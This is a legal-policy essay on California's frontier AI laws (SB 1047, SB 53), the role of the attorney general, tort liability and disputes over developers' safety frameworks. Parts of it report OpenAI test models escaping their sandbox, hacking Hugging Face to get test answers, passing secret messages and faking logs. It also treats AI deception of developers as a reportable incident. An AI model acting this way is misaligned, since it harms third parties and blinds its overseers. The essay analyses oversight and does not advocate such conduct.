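# Can state attorneys general and courts enforce technical safety standards for frontier AI?

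## What SB 1047 and SB 53 gave the Attorney General and the courts to do

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and only a few companies can afford to train them. American states have begun to pass laws meant to keep these models from contributing to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a second bill, SB 53, in 2025. Both bills relied on the state's attorney general (AG) to sue companies that broke the rules in the ordinary courts. Critics doubt that prosecutors and judges can decide technical questions of AI safety, and would rather give the work to a specialist agency, licensed private verifiers, or the federal government.

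That doubt applies more to some parts of enforcement than to others. Enforcement involves setting a standard, detecting a breach, proving it, and obtaining a remedy. Doing this well requires technical expertise, access to information held mostly by the companies, enough speed to act while action can still help, and a remedy strong enough to change what a company does. Each task requires a different mix of these, so checking whether a company followed its published safety plan takes much less AI expertise than judging whether the plan was any good. A technical institute may have that expertise but no power to make a company hand over its records, which courts do routinely.

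An attorney general (AG) is a state's chief legal officer. California's is an elected politician who runs the state Department of Justice and can investigate companies and sue them on the public's behalf. A civil enforcement suit usually starts with an investigation, in which the AG's lawyers can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. If they conclude that the company has broken a statute, they file a complaint setting out the facts and the law. The company can ask the judge to dismiss the case. If the judge refuses, each side can demand evidence from the other and hire expert witnesses. To win, the AG generally has to show that the violation more likely than not happened. The court can't impose a prison sentence in a civil suit, but it can impose a civil penalty (in effect a fine), award damages to people who were harmed, or issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop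 doing it. A full case can take years, though a judge can grant a temporary injunction within days if waiting would cause irreparable damage.

A regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration employs its own scientists, writes detailed rules and keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and works. An AG does none of this by default. Much of the fight over the two California bills was about how many of these functions to add, and whether the state should be able to act against inadequate safety measures before any harm had happened (pre-harm enforcement).

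### SB 1047 as introduced

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The first text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and others of similar ability. It required a developer to decide, before training such a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to build a mass-casualty weapon or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on infrastructure. A developer that could not rule these out needed strong cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down, and a written safety and security protocol for testing the model and limiting its risks. Later laws call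 this kind of protocol a safety framework.

The bill would have given most of the technical work to a new office in the state's Department of Technology, the Frontier Model Division. Its staff would have issued safety standards, which developers without a positive determination would have had to implement. They would also have reviewed companies' annual certifications, received reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, accredited outside bodies to check developers, and advised the AG on possible violations. For lawsuits by injured people, they would have drafted jury instructions on matters such as how a developer's protocol compared with its competitors'. The bill also treated certain risks as foreseeable once the Division, the federal AI Safety Institute or another developer of a comparable model had identified them, so a judge would not have had to decide from scratch whether the developer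 should have foreseen them.

The text required the Attorney General to sue whenever there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law. A court could then fine the developer a share of the model's development cost for any violation, even if no one had been harmed. It could order the company to stop, or to delete the model, only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

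The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode (then called Encode Justice) sponsored the bill, which in California means that they helped write and promote it. In *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded Wiener's argument that the state had spent a decade learning what happens when a new technology grows without anyone evaluating or mitigating its risks. The committee agreed, and added that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures that the companies already claimed to follow. It also quoted warnings from current and former employees of AI companies that their employers have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. If they are right, voluntary plans need an enforcer, and pairing the two offices makes sense. The Division would have had the knowledge of AI that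 the AG lacks, but would have relied on the AG to sue.

Business groups objected to the Division from the start. In April 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce called the Division's mandate "ambiguous and ambitious" and warned that new state safety tests could conflict with federal rules (CalChamber, 2024).

### The committee changes of June and July 2024

In June the Assembly committee removed the developers' self-exemption, by then called the "limited duty exemption", partly because companies claiming it had to vouch for models that did not exist yet. Every developer of a covered model would now need a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The drafters explained only that "reasonable assurance" did not mean full certainty or practical certainty.

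The same amendments gave the Division more power but also placed new limits on it. From 2027, it would be able to change by regulation how much computing power brings a model under the law. It would also accredit the auditors whom every developer would have to hire from 2028. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection believed the Division would then decide both who fell under the law and how strictly it applied. The committee therefore moved the Division into the Government Operations Agency, which oversees a range of state administrative departments, and placed it under a five-member Board of Frontier Models with seats for academia, industry and the open-source community. The amendments also required developers only to "consider" the Division's guidance, where the February text had told them to implement it.

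In the California Legislature's *Bill Text* of 3 July, the AG "may" rather than "shall" sue, and the accreditation scheme had been reduced to guidance on how to audit. The bill kept the core of pre-harm enforcement, since from January 2026 the AG could seek a large fine for any violation, whether or not it caused harm.

### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, objected to that core in a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. Anthropic (2024) supported the bill's aims but not its text. It argued mainly that nobody yet knew which precautions work, so the state and its agencies might "simply be wrong about what is actually effective", and companies would spend their effort complying with bad rules. As evidence, it said that senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the company's own safety framework,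 and that applying it to the first product launch still turned up many ambiguities. Officials who had never built a frontier model would presumably do worse at writing such rules.

Anthropic proposed a division of labour that has shaped the debate since:

- Developers must write and publish a protocol, but the state does not decide what goes into it.
- Before any harm, the state enforces only publication, implementation and honesty, with an exception for imminent catastrophic risks.
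- If a catastrophe happens and a weak protocol materially contributed to it, the developer shares liability, and the quality of the protocol counts in deciding whether it took reasonable care (roughly, the precautions that a sensible company would take in the circumstances).

With enforcement cut down in this way, Anthropic argued, California would not need the Division at all.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, but its argument is worth taking seriously. Its own framework was less than a year old and reportedly the first in the industry, so detailed rules written in 2024 would probably have aged badly. However, the proposal would leave the technical judgement to a judge or jury, who would have to decide after a catastrophe whether the company's protocol fell short of best practice and whether the shortfall contributed to the disaster. They would have hindsight and possibly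 several more years of research to draw on, but a layperson would find this question no easier than the one Anthropic did not trust an agency to answer.

The more serious objection is that a penalty after a catastrophe comes too late. In June the committee had already quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, as saying that waiting for concrete harms would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late". Anthropic's answer is that liability works in advance, because a company that expects to pay for a disaster will try to prevent one. Much of negligence law works this way, but it works less well when the damage could exceed what the company could pay, and it depends on the company believing in the risk. Anthropic counted it as an advantage that honest sceptics of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it, "at their own peril". But the public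 would also be at risk, and the state could not step in until the danger was imminent, and might not know about it even then.

### SB 1047 as passed

Wiener accepted much of this in August and removed the Division. The bill's campaigners explained in their *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that stakeholders had worried about excessive institutional overhead, and Wiener's office pointed out that the bill had always relied on the AG for enforcement. Wiener said the changes addressed "core concerns from industry leaders" but did not give every party all it had asked for, Campus Technology reported in *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

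The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), gave three of the Division's jobs to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computing thresholds, setting binding audit rules, and issuing safety guidance. A Board of Frontier Models, now with nine members (among them experts in AI safety, weapons and infrastructure cybersecurity), had to approve the agency's work. Wiener's office was right that the AG had always been the one to sue, but the final text did not reassign the Division's job of advising the AG on violations. Instead, it gave the AG annual compliance statements, incident reports within 72 hours, and access on request to unredacted protocols and audit reports.

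"Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply in negligence cases. The Legislature listed four factors for courts to weigh: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These closely resemble the points that, as of February, the Division was to include in its draft jury instructions, so the statute itself now gave courts part of the technical help that the Division would have provided.

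Under the February version of SB 1047, the Attorney General could have won fines for any violation, but an injunction only after harm or an imminent threat. The final text roughly reversed this. An injunction was available for any violation, but a developer that breached its safety duties would pay a fine only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Auditors and cloud-computing companies could still pay smaller fines without any harm. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the injunction clause now followed ordinary California law, under which a judge grants an injunction only against a wrong that threatens irreparable injury.

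| Task | As introduced, February 2024 | After committee changes, July 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Division issues standards that developers must implement | Division, under a five-member board, issues guidance that developers must consider | Government Operations Agency issues guidance, with the approval of a nine-member board; duty of reasonable care |
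| Learning of a breach | Certifications and incident reports go to the Division | The same, plus outside audits from 2028 | Compliance statements and incident reports go to the AG; yearly outside audits from 2026 |
| Proving it | AG, with the Division's advice | AG, with the Division's advice | AG, with access to protocols and audit reports |
| Obtaining a remedy | Fines for any violation; injunctions only after harm or imminent threat | The same, with fines from 2026 | Fines on developers for safety breaches only after harm or imminent threat; injunctions for any violation |

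Anthropic (2024) wrote again on 21 August, this time to Newsom. It placed the new bill halfway between the original and its own proposal, and thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. It still worried that less visible provisions allowed enforcement before harm. The agency's guidance on protocols was not binding, but its rules for auditors were, and auditors had to check compliance with the whole law, including the duty of reasonable care, so an official view of good practice might reach developers through their auditors. The AG could also seek an injunction over any part of the law before harm had occurred, which Anthropic called "a vector for overreach". Anthropic seems to have read the text correctly on both points. Whether these provisions count against the bill depends on how one answers the objection about acting too late, since an early injunction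 is about the only tool in the final text that could have stopped a dangerous release before the danger was imminent.

### The veto and the working group

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes his reasons at length. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He also wanted regulation to rest on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. These objections had little to do with prosecutors or judges. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Wiener, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of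 massive corporations.

Newsom then asked a working group for a better-grounded approach. Its leaders, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The report endorsed no particular bill. Its "trust, but verify" approach would let companies manage their risks but make them disclose how they do it, with incident reporting and outside assessment as checks. Like Anthropic, the group started from the fact that the companies know the most about their own models. But in passages that the committee reproduces, it argues for getting that knowledge to policymakers and independent experts, and compares AI with tobacco, whose manufacturers knew about the link to lung cancer and hid it.

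### SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt a smaller bill, SB 53, around the report. The July 2025 version, announced in his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, required the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the AG within 15 days. This version gave the AG a larger role than any other version of either bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the AG would receive and review the incident reports, bring the lawsuits, and from 2027 redefine by regulation which developers the law covered. The committee also added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow.

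The Department of Justice would have needed people to do this work, and a fiscal analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 53* put the cost of reviewing reports, investigating and enforcing in the low millions of dollars a year. In the same session the Legislature was considering SB 69, a separate bill to build up AI expertise inside the department. The department expected to need 28 staff and outside consultants for that, at about $7 million a year once the programme was running.

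Then, in early September, opponents won a round of cuts, which the committee's second analysis lists:

- The audits went.
- So did the AG's power to adjust definitions by regulation. The Department of Technology would instead send the Legislature recommendations each year.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue above which a company counts as a "large" developer rose from $100 million to $500 million a year.
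- Most kinds of critical safety incident now had to involve actual harm. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) no longer counted unless it led to death or injury.
- A false statement about risk escaped the ban if the company had made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

Incident reports now go first to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, instead of the Attorney General (AG), who brings any lawsuit. OES may share the reports with other departments, and employees can still take their concerns directly to the AG.

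The resulting enforcement clause, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, makes a large developer liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the AG can sue for it. No court applying this clause will have to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release, which was the central question under SB 1047. The first three grounds look like ordinary work for a prosecutor, but deciding whether a company complied with its framework could get technical, depending on what the company wrote in it.

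SB 53's provisions for enforcement before harm occurs are close to what Anthropic asked for in July 2024, including the 15 days for reporting incidents, and by September 2025 the company supported the bill. Anthropic had also asked for liability when a poor framework helps to cause a catastrophe, but the enforcement clause includes no such liability and leaves the matter to general law. In August 2024, Anthropic wrote that with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 does require a large developer to cover a list of topics in its framework, including how it sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses them and how it protects the weights. But a developer that addresses every topic weakly, and then does what it wrote, has not violated its framework.

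## Setting a standard that a court can apply

Suppose a developer lets its staff use a new model that is very good at hacking, and monitors it only by reviewing afterwards what it has done. If the AG thinks this is unsafe and sues, the judge or jury will face a different question depending on the kind of standard in the law:

- Under a duty of reasonable care, like the one in the final SB 1047, they decide whether a sensible developer would have used monitoring that could stop the model in time.
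- Under SB 53, they decide whether the company's own published framework promised such monitoring.
- Under an agency's detailed rule, they might decide only whether the model scored above a set level on a named test, and whether the required monitor was running.

Each approach requires someone to make the technical judgement: the court under a reasonable care standard, mostly the company under SB 53, and the agency under detailed rules.

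### Reasonable care

Jurors deciding whether a company took reasonable care usually hear what others in the industry do. That evidence carries a lot of weight but isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, few tug owners supplied radios that could have picked up the weather forecast. The court held the tugs' owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful precaution. This matters for frontier AI because a handful of companies set the custom and all are under pressure to release quickly.

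Courts also weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm. In an example with invented probabilities, a precaution that removes a 0.01% chance of $500 million in damage, the damage threshold in SB 1047's definition of catastrophe, is worth up to $50,000. If the chance is 1%, the same precaution is worth up to $5 million. A company that refused to spend $1 million on it would be negligent if the probability was 1% but not if it was 0.01%, and nobody can measure such a probability well enough to tell which case applies.

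The uncertainty matters less for precautions that cost very little, which a careful company would take at either figure. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a multistate letter the following month, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that the environment was isolated. A jury could assess that complaint without quantifying the risk of catastrophe. But the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI could answer that an ordinary check would have missed the flaw, and the jury would then need experts to explain what better isolation would have involved.

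Opponents of SB 1047 disliked this sort of uncertainty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called the exceptions in the bill's definition of a "full shutdown" "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and feared that developers would be liable for uses they couldn't control. The committee rewrote the shutdown definition, so some of the vagueness was just bad drafting. Anthropic worried more about an agency with wide latitude, which might act on "its opinions or political agenda". It asked for an exact cost threshold at which a modified model would count as a new one, but for looser testing requirements, because safety plans were still "wet clay". Companies want to know precisely whether a law covers them, but they also want room to experiment with how they comply. It's hard to give them that flexibility without also letting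 a court disagree with their choices.

Supporters could reply that courts already apply reasonable care to surgeons, drug makers and structural engineers, and that no statute lists everything a bridge designer must check. SB 1047 would not have created the duty of reasonable care. Anthropic wrote that the bill could be seen as mostly "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law", the law under which injured people sue for wrongs such as negligence. Common-law negligence and strict liability claims don't depend on a statute about AI, and Florida's AG included both when suing OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

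I'm not aware of any legal reason why this reply should fail for AI, but the comparison with medicine is generous.

Best practices for frontier AI are still, as Anthropic put it, "the subject of original scientific research". A jury judging a frontier developer would therefore have little comparable to the evidence available when judging a surgeon, which can include thousands of earlier operations and guidelines that most surgeons accept.

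### How a court learns the technical facts

Judges and jurors get most of their technical knowledge from expert witnesses, whom each side hires and the other side cross-examines. In California, an expert may give an opinion on a subject beyond common experience if it would help the jury, but the judge must exclude opinions that rest on speculation. The state's supreme court explained that duty in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), where an expert had projected very large lost profits for a small dental-implant company. Under *People v. Kelly* (1976), the relevant scientific community must also generally accept a new scientific technique before evidence from it can be admitted. Judges can appoint a neutral expert as well, but they seldom do.

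This works well enough where methods are settled, such as reading computer logs to see whether a monitor was running. It works badly for the number in the illustration above, because a judge could well exclude as speculation an expert's opinion that a model had a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe. A new test for dangerous capabilities might fail the *Kelly* standard if researchers disagree about what it measures. Such exclusions would usually hurt the AG more than the company, because the AG has to prove the case. A neutral expert could correct for hired witnesses who exaggerate, but couldn't settle disagreements within the field.

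### The tort scholars' case for courts

Some legal scholars still want to rely more heavily on courts. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that developers impose risks on the public without bearing the cost, and that liability corrects this directly. Developers understand their models better than regulators do, so if they had to pay for the risks, they would look for the cheapest ways to reduce them, including research that no rule would have required. Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

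Weil concedes that reasonable care raises difficult questions for courts in such a technical field. He prefers strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm its system causes however careful it was, so the court needn't decide which precautions were sensible. He also thinks negligence law pushes companies to adopt only well-established safety practices, which is a serious weakness because there are so few of them.

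Neither rule deters a company from risking a harm much larger than it could pay for. Large corporations facing extensive liabilities have often gone bankrupt and left plaintiffs with "pennies on the dollar", according to *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*. To address this, Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, where a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more. In his example, an AI system deceives people into joining a drug trial, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, for which compensation comes to $10 million. If the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each plaintiff would receive a further $20 million in punitive damages.

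The punitive award in this example is 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would satisfy the Constitution. Courts also generally require malice or recklessness, which Weil expects plaintiffs could seldom prove. State courts or legislatures could relax the malice requirement, but they couldn't remove the constitutional limit. The proposal also requires the jury to estimate the chance of catastrophe, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary. If the jury put that chance at 0.02%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil calls estimating these risks a "formidable epistemic challenge", but points out that regulators have to do it too, at least implicitly, and without the evidence that a real failure provides. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks an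 agency would avoid the problem, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate reliable.

The scheme also works only if near misses happen before a catastrophe. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that companies might eliminate the small failures that get them sued without doing much about the large ones. He would therefore tie punitive damages closely to how strongly each kind of failure is linked to catastrophic risk.

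Causation is another obstacle. The California Chamber of Commerce thought liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. Anthropic disagreed, arguing that a laptop maker can't realistically stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse. That seems right for direct misuse, but some routes to harm are too indirect for any court to plausibly hold the original developer liable. Weil gives the example of Meta releasing a model openly, Chinese companies learning from it, and OpenAI responding to the competition by rushing out a system that causes harm.

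Lawsuits are also slow, and dangerous models might arrive before courts have set the precedents developers need to predict their liability. Weil accepts this and wants legislatures to set the liability rules in advance. He would also require insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities. Before deploying a model, a developer would have to satisfy an insurer or find enough capital to insure itself. In practice, insurers would make many of the technical judgements.

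An AG enforcing a safety statute can avoid several of these difficulties. Under SB 53, the AG can seek a penalty without an injured plaintiff or proof that a weak precaution caused a disaster.

### The developer's own framework

The best-documented dispute over SB 53's standard began in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), treated the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity because OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached that threshold. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Misalignment means a model working against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

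OpenAI denied breaking the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said the safeguards applied only if a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, and it admitted that its framework's wording was ambiguous.

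Whether the safeguards depended on autonomy is a question of wording. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table with one column describing each risk and another listing the safeguards. For High cybersecurity risk, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear only in the risk column. OpenAI can argue that the columns should be read together, since the safeguards are "risk-specific" and the passage about autonomy explains why this safeguard is required. But the safeguards column contains other conditions, and OpenAI could have included autonomy there too. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, both found the text unambiguous. Their reading, that the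 safeguards didn't depend on autonomy, seems more natural.

A judge needs no expertise in AI to choose between these readings. Courts interpret contracts and statutes all the time, and an AG could demand the drafts and emails that show what OpenAI meant in 2025. If the critics are right about the wording, most of the technical dispute is resolved, because OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal deployment.

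If OpenAI is right about the wording, the court has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, which is much harder. OpenAI was supposed to be developing a robust test for this but didn't have one, so it relied on substitute benchmarks and the judgement of its own experts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, had seen some evidence of autonomy, as the model was still finding new results after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI had treated the model's hacking ability as High because it couldn't rule out that level, and argued that it should have been equally cautious about autonomy. None of this proves that the model could have carried out a serious attack undirected, which is roughly how the framework defines the capability. The AG would have to show that the model more likely than not had this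 capability, so the lack of a good test would favour OpenAI.

The AG's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims for unfair competition and public nuisance and doesn't mention SB 53.

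That attack also revived the argument about the framework. The models involved reportedly operated on their own for days, which makes it hard to claim that OpenAI's newer models lack long-range autonomy, but is little evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. Several safety experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the "Critical" level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, agreed based on a plain reading of the framework, but saw room for dispute. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the flaws in this attack qualified. It can also do so by carrying out a novel attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal, and a court would need experts to say what counts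 as novel or well defended. A court applying a company's own framework can therefore face questions nearly as technical as those under reasonable care.

### Whether the standard rewards vague promises

If a company can lose in court only for breaking its own promises, it has a reason to promise less. Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project collected examples from several developers in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, Elon Musk's company xAI made an unusually exact commitment not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Google had promised new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". When an update to its Deep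 Think mode more than doubled an earlier Gemini model's score on a reasoning test, Google at first said the existing evaluations still applied. An AG would find it far easier to prove a breach of xAI's promise than of Google's, because xAI's specified a test and a threshold.

Anthropic kept its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document and published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding measures for them. The Midas Project campaigns on this issue and may be uncharitable about motives, but an AG would find little to enforce in the thinner document. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the OpenAI case, that the law would punish a company for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them.

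Developers have other reasons to make serious commitments, including their reputation with customers and staff. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, considers SB 53's flexibility a strength because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. But precise wording wouldn't solve the problem by itself. OpenAI said it would clarify future versions of its framework by stating the narrower meaning it says it always intended. That would make the framework easier for a court to apply but less demanding.

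An agency's detailed rules would remove this incentive, since the company would no longer write its own standard. They would also help in negligence cases: in California, a court presumes negligence when someone breaks a safety regulation and causes the kind of injury the regulation was meant to prevent. Disputes about scope would remain, as xAI's argument about coding models suggests, and a company could challenge the rule itself in court. Weil's more basic objection is that nobody can yet write rules that would make arbitrarily capable AI safe, and he thinks developers who expected to pay for harm would very likely follow the clearly worthwhile rules anyway. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives some reason to doubt this prediction, because OpenAI had written the requirement itself and, on the more natural reading, still released the model without meeting it.

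## Finding a breach, proving it and obtaining a remedy

Critics found the possible breach over GPT-5.3-Codex by comparing two documents that OpenAI had published. But many failures inside an AI company leave no public record, so an enforcer has to rely on the company to report them, employees to speak up, or someone outside to notice the damage, as the victim did in July 2026.

### Learning of a breach

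SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another public safety agency. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm (the law defines such risks as ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident);
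- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

OpenAI switched off its models' usual safety filters before the test that led to the July attack. Hundreds of AI agents running on those models then spent several days attacking Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

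An OES official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the deception category could have applied. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already analysed that category for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, and found every element uncertain. KQED took the law to exclude the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which seems right because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to tempt the models into deceiving their developer. They thought the hardest element to show would be a materially increased catastrophic risk, since the attack did limited financial damage and came nowhere near causing mass casualties.

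They also wrote before anyone outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That makes deception easier to prove than it was when OES gave its view. A court could still disagree with OES, but an AG seeking a penalty would have to explain why OpenAI should have filed a report that the state's own agency considered unnecessary.

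Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer often can't tell whether an incident involved deception, or showed a greater risk of catastrophe, until someone has investigated it. The duty to report therefore depends on facts that the report is supposed to bring out. Even a mandatory report needs little more than a date and a short summary. OpenAI wouldn't have to explain how secure the test environment was, or whether it had seen earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when they cause no harm, and would let an agency adjust the details by regulation and investigate afterwards.

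A wider duty would still start only when the developer discovers the problem, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. If the law had required OpenAI to report that activity, the state might have learned of it two months before the attack. Senator Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the July incident, and he is probably right. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, even if no one was injured, as long as the behaviour "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm.

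OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California on 21 August to widen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. This definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not agents taking over OpenAI's own systems, which California later alleged had also happened. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, so lawmakers had little time to act on it.

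### The hold that California and Delaware had over OpenAI

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, already had some influence over OpenAI that didn't depend on SB 53. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and attorneys general supervise charities to make sure their assets serve their charitable purpose. When OpenAI wanted to turn its business arm into a more conventional company, it needed both attorneys general not to object.

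Rob Bonta, California's AG, investigated and negotiated for a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI then signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October 2025, and Delaware's AG, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection the next day. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had criticised the restructuring, counted 20 concessions in the two documents. They include the following:

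- When deciding on safety and security, directors of the new for-profit company may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They can't weigh the shareholders' financial interests against it.
- The nonprofit appoints the company's board, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
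- OpenAI must give advance notice of major changes in its governance. AI CERTs, a training company, reports that California can also hire outside experts at OpenAI's expense.

These terms mostly determine who makes safety decisions and for what reasons. They don't specify which precautions OpenAI must take, so a lot depends on whether the nonprofit is independent of the business. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) called the safeguards for that independence an important unanswered question, and OpenAI didn't respond when asked for details. Delaware's condition doesn't rule out the problem, because any nonprofit directors who also sit on the company's board will be supervising themselves. Not For Private Gain considered the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the original plan, but thought the restructuring was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

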